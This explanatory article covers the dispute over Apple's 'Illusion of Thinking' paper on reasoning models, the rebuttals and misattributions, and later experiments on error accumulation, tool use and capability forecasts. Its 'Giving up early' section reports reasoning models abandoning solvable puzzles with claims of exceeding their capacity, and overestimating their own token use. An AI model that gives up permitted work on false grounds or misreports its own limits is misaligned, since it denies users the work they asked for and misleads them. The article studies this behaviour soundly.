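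Lawsen explained the origin of the reply in a blog post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. Kellogg (2025) quoted from it in *Bluesky Thread* on 16 June. Lawsen had intended "obvious satire", but then heard from a researcher in the field who regularly had to review conference submissions of about this quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up", Lawsen wrote. The Decoder quoted another passage, which described going viral as "kind of scary".

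By then the reply had spread through the press as serious research. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025), published on 13 June, called it a "detailed rebuttal" and repeated the claim that models like Claude were close to their output limits at eight disks. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* presented it as an effective attack on Apple's methods but did not say that Apple was wrong. Fudzilla, which had mocked the models on 11 June for failing at a toddler's puzzles, credited Lawsen on 16 June with "surgical precision" in rebutting the Apple paper.

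The byline misled some readers about who was behind it. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* took "C. Opus, Anthropic" to mean that the company had answered Apple, and had to add a correction. The article also described the impossible puzzle as getting six people across in a three-person boat, but six people are only three pairs, who can cross in a boat that size.

On 21 June, Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) drew attention to a third paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", whose abstract called the reply by Opus and Lawsen "a compelling critique". Five months later, people were still misattributing the reply. The Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group for machine-learning papers, discussed it as the work of Anthropic researchers, and Hongsup Shin (2025) published an account of the meeting on 20 November. Shin added a correction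 on 26 November after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the error.

Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, compared the affair to the Sokal hoax of 1996, in which a physicist got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural studies journal. He complained that people were still sharing the "error-ridden joke" as if it were convincing. The comparison fits the readers who accepted the token arithmetic without checking it, but not the whole reply, because the reply is right that the boat cannot take six pairs across. Marcus's calculation for eight disks answers the length argument better than pointing out that its author was joking.

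Shin thought the satire worked because it expressed concerns that many researchers share. Shin singled out one as legitimate, the difference between a model that cannot solve a puzzle and one that could but stops. Shin also noted that this difference does not fully explain the results, particularly the failures when the models were given the algorithm.

### Apple's revision, November 2025

The revised paper has a new appendix that answers five criticisms without naming the critics. Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks because of the concerns about length. The introduction had described performance as collapsing to zero and now has "near-zero", but the results section still describes both kinds of model as having "collapsed to zero" on hard puzzles, and the abstract still contains "complete accuracy collapse".

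In one of several new experiments, the team also tested whether the randomness in how models choose tokens had caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks with the randomness switched off. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9 disks, so randomness had helped slightly in this case.

Another experiment addressed the objection that a recipe for the Tower of Hanoi is useless to models that already know it. The team added an algorithm for Checker Jumping to the prompt, reasoning that models are probably less familiar with it, and again found no meaningful improvement. But while the Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, the Checker Jumping algorithm instructs the model to try each possible move in turn and backtrack when it gets stuck, which leaves all the searching to the model. The result is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow prescribed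 steps.

The revised paper also changes the comparison between puzzles. Critics had argued that River Crossing is harder than the Tower of Hanoi because the player has more options at each step. The team replied that for the sizes it tested, there are far fewer possible 11-move crossings than possible 255-move Hanoi sequences. That is true, but a player who knows the Hanoi recipe doesn't have to search through those sequences. Overall, the revised paper is more cautious about such comparisons, and the team says it uses complexity mainly to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle rather than to compare puzzles.

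The team left its most disputed conclusion, about possible "fundamental barriers", in place.

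## Later tests and the "cul-de-sac" forecast

Models also failed with eight disks and with three actor-agent pairs, which the output limit and the impossible puzzles do not explain. From July 2025 on, researchers reran the puzzles, split them into smaller pieces and built new tests to find out why. The simplest explanation is that models make occasional mistakes, and a long solution gives them more chances to make one.

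### Small errors in long solutions

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before. It will then write a perfect solution of M moves with probability p^M. For the Tower of Hanoi, that gives:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | Perfect solutions if 99.9% are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
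| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

The error rate is constant within each column. The fall looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, which roughly squares the success rate, so 28% becomes 8% and then 0.6%. A chart with the number of disks along the bottom, like Apple's, therefore shows a steep drop even though the error rate is steady.

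In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues answered the related objection about randomness by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always outputs its most probable token. Without randomness, R1 collapsed one disk earlier in the Tower of Hanoi. The difference was much larger in Blocks World, where it collapsed at 4 blocks. With randomness, it solved 44.1% of the 4-block puzzles and lasted until 30 blocks. The team concluded that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse.

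That is probably right, but errors can still compound at temperature zero. If a model has lost track of a disk, it may assign the highest probability to a wrong move, and it will then write that move every time. The setting therefore doesn't make errors rarer. Averaging repeated runs also adds little, because the same prompt should produce nearly the same reply each time. A score of zero at eight disks thus amounts to little more than one failed attempt.

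A small, constant error rate cannot explain every failure, though. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time should solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle in about 90% of attempts and the 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle in about 79%, but the models Apple tested failed at both. They must have made errors far more often on these puzzles, which fits Lawrence Chan's view that searching for a solution is harder than following a recipe.

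If a model makes errors at a constant rate in the Tower of Hanoi, its first mistake should come at about the same point in every large tower, on average around move 100 if 99% of its moves are right. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. Some of this difference may be chance, since at that rate about 40% of attempts would go wrong within 50 moves, but chance would not explain a consistent shift towards earlier mistakes.

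Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that p^M fits real models poorly because errors at different points in a reply are related. They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens. If attention is slightly off, the inaccuracies add up as the text grows, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

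accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. This curve stays near 100% for longer than p^M and then drops faster. A model that succeeds half the time at some length would succeed 94% of the time at half that length and 16% at twice that length. With a constant error rate, the figures would be 71% and 25%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk solution. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list would not help, and gave the models a rule for finding which disk moves next. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, identifies the disk. Move 4 is 100 in binary, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted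 curve, and they concluded that the cause was an accumulation of small errors, not a failure of reasoning.

One of the cases where the curve failed complicates this conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in ordinary addition did not follow the curve at all, and the researchers suspected that the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. When the prompt forced it to use a single method, the curve fitted again. Apple's team had similarly said that models do not apply the same method consistently across Tower of Hanoi puzzles of different sizes. Accumulating errors and inconsistent methods may both contribute to the models' failures.

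Even the steeper curve does not explain Claude's results. With q at 2, a model that solves just under 80% of 7-disk puzzles should still solve about 30% of 8-disk puzzles, but Claude solved almost none.

### Giving up early

Part of the gap may come from attempts that models abandoned. Chan had seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet decline to work through a nine-disk puzzle because the list of moves would be too long. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how common this behaviour is, calling it "context anxiety". They gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all short enough to solve within the models' output limits. A panel of other models then checked the chains of thought for statements such as "exceeds my capacity".

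Such statements accompanied 73.4% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% of those by DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models at the centre of Apple's study. Both gave up on the hardest problems almost every time. The share was much lower for some other models: 19.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also asked the models afterwards how many tokens they had used. Models whose output had expressed concern about space overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%.

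This supports Chan's explanation for the drop in thinking tokens near the collapse. It could also explain why mistakes came earlier in larger towers, if models were more likely to stop working out the moves when the list looked longer.

But a model that gives up on a puzzle might have failed it anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without any such worries, using only even numbers of disks, and then tested it on odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of worried replies fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from one puzzle in 30 (3.3%) to two (6.7%). This model could have solved very few of the puzzles it gave up on. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted most of the puzzles they failed.

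### Splitting up the work

If the length of the list is the problem, a model should do better when it can write the solution in stages. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a few moves at a time, each time continuing from where the previous moves had ended, and ran ten trials for each tower size from 3 to 10 disks. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

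Four months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) described a system that completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model from OpenAI, and no code-running tools. In each call, the model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned just one move and the resulting position. A program then passed that position to the next call.

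The system also checked each move by voting. It collected at least three answers per move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other, and it threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where k is the required lead. If the model is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a billion. The independence assumption held up fairly well: in two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. A few moves were stubborn, and one needed 18 rounds.

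This does not overturn Apple's result, because no single model planned and tracked the whole solution, but it does narrow down the cause. The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson's team added disks, so even a small model can handle a position with 20 disks. The problem arises when a model has to produce hundreds of moves in a row on its own, with nothing to catch the first mistake. The contrast with the Gemini experiment suggests that shorter outputs alone are not enough, and that the supplied strategy and the voting accounted for much of the success.

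In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning from execution with a much simpler task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a sequence of words. The task required no planning or recall from training. Even so, the best of the small and medium-sized models that answered directly, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

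The researchers also planted wrong sums in the conversation. Standard models, including very large ones, then made more errors, while the reasoning models tested did not. This effect cannot explain Apple's scores for the final lists, because Apple failed a solution at its first wrong move, but it does show an advantage of reasoning models in long tasks. DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one go without writing out its steps, whereas R1 did more than 100.

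Sinha's team then looked for the longest sum that leading reasoning models could complete in a single reply at least 80% of the time. The limit was 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after Apple's paper. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. An 11-disk tower takes a similar number of moves, 2,047, but the sum is easier because its numbers can be added in any order, while each disk move depends on the one before.

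The paper also argues that the same compounding means a small gain in per-step accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. A model with constant per-step accuracy p completes half its attempts at tasks of about ln 2/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. In the Tower of Hanoi, that tenfold increase in length adds only about three disks, so the puzzle is a poor way to measure this kind of progress.

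### River Crossing with a bigger boat

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran River Crossing with slightly modified Apple prompts, testing only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no search when the boat holds four. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, and nobody ever meets a rival's agent without their own agent present. With five pairs and a three-seat boat, few sequences work and most choices lead to dead ends. The size of a puzzle is therefore a bad guide to its difficulty, as critics of Apple's use of "complexity" had said.

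The researchers blamed Apple's River Crossing results on the unsolvable versions. That goes too far, because the models Apple tested already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. But Gemini had little difficulty with two-person boats, which Apple used for two and three pairs, so at least some of the early failures seem specific to the models Apple tested rather than general to reasoning models.

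### Tests on newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported the same overall pattern as Apple's paper. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models did well on small versions but often lost more than half their accuracy beyond some size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

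The team's interpretation is weaker than its data. The team assumed that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually and that an abrupt collapse would point to superficial pattern matching. Yet in the same paper, the team gives the p^M formula and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. A system that applies the right method but occasionally slips would therefore fail the team's test of genuine reasoning.

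*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested later models on a task that none of them could have memorised. Each problem has a long, randomly generated logical formula that is hidden from the model. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to cancel out the effect of the known terms to identify the next one. A guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

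| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus still showed the pattern in the Guardian's headline, doing well on small problems but almost never on large ones. The models had to find only one term per problem, but with 127 known terms, that means evaluating about 2,000 small pieces of logic without a mistake. A computer program can do this instantly, and the models could write that program.

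To find out what made the difference, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then took away their ability to run it. The models could still see the working program and had several chances to revise their answers, but their accuracy on the next step was no better than guessing. These models can clearly have a correct method without being able to carry it out.

### Whether tools should count

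Apple's team did not let the models it tested run code, and people still disagree about whether that was the right test. Chan argued that if a model solves a puzzle by writing and running a program, that should count as reasoning. Gary Marcus wanted AGI to combine human adaptability with machine reliability.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools make AI systems more helpful without improving their reasoning. They cited the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook. They argued that a system could similarly use tools well without understanding the problem. They also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

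Sol and Opus failed almost every large problem by hand but solved nearly all of them by writing code, so a model can program well even when it is bad at carrying out the steps itself. The Chinese room argument is harder to dismiss for the Tower of Hanoi, where a model can copy a famous program from memory. But the team acknowledged that tools become valuable when the code for solving a problem is unknown and takes reasoning to develop. The hidden formulas are much closer to that case than the Tower of Hanoi is.

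Marcus's demand for reliability is, if anything, easier to meet with tools. A model that hands a long calculation to a program is like a person using a calculator, a comparison Marcus made himself. This setup also combines a neural network with explicit rules, as he had recommended. He can still fairly say that the network alone did not become reliable.

Forbidding tools makes sense in a test of how a network behaves by itself. But anyone who wants to forecast what AI systems will be able to do has to allow tools, because people use these systems with them.

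### The forecast after eighteen months

Andrew Rogoyski's "potential cul-de-sac" was about the second question, whether the methods of 2025 could lead much further. The best measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon on its mostly software-related tasks had been about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set. METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Sinha and colleagues had cited seven months from METR's earlier work, so progress seems to have sped up, although the newer tasks are different.

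Models have also solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, the question in one of the Millennium Prize problems. Koplow and colleagues cite the manuscript, *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those they learned from. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the computer-checked proof and the simpler ones that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal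 Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

These results make it hard to call the method stuck. Today's systems are still built around language models trained to reason at length, the kind Apple tested. They also run code, check their work and often operate in teams, so one could still defend the remark by defining "current approaches" narrowly, as a single model writing out its reasoning without tools. Whether these models lead to AGI is a separate question, and a method can advance quickly for eighteen months and stall later.

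None of this shows that the models can now write out a 10-disk solution unaided. A model working on a day-long software task can run its program, see it fail and fix it, whereas one illegal move ended an attempt in Apple's tests. The proofs also don't require a model to produce a thousand disk moves without an error. The ability to carry out a long procedure unaided and the ability to do long, difficult work have turned out to be much less closely connected than people assumed when they reacted to the Apple paper.

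The more serious doubts now concern open-ended tasks and AI's practical effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect its effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by its capabilities. Much of the evidence against the cul-de-sac forecast comes from tasks with verifiable answers, including formal proofs, which a computer can check, and the tasks behind METR's 27-hour figure. However, METR's report also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.
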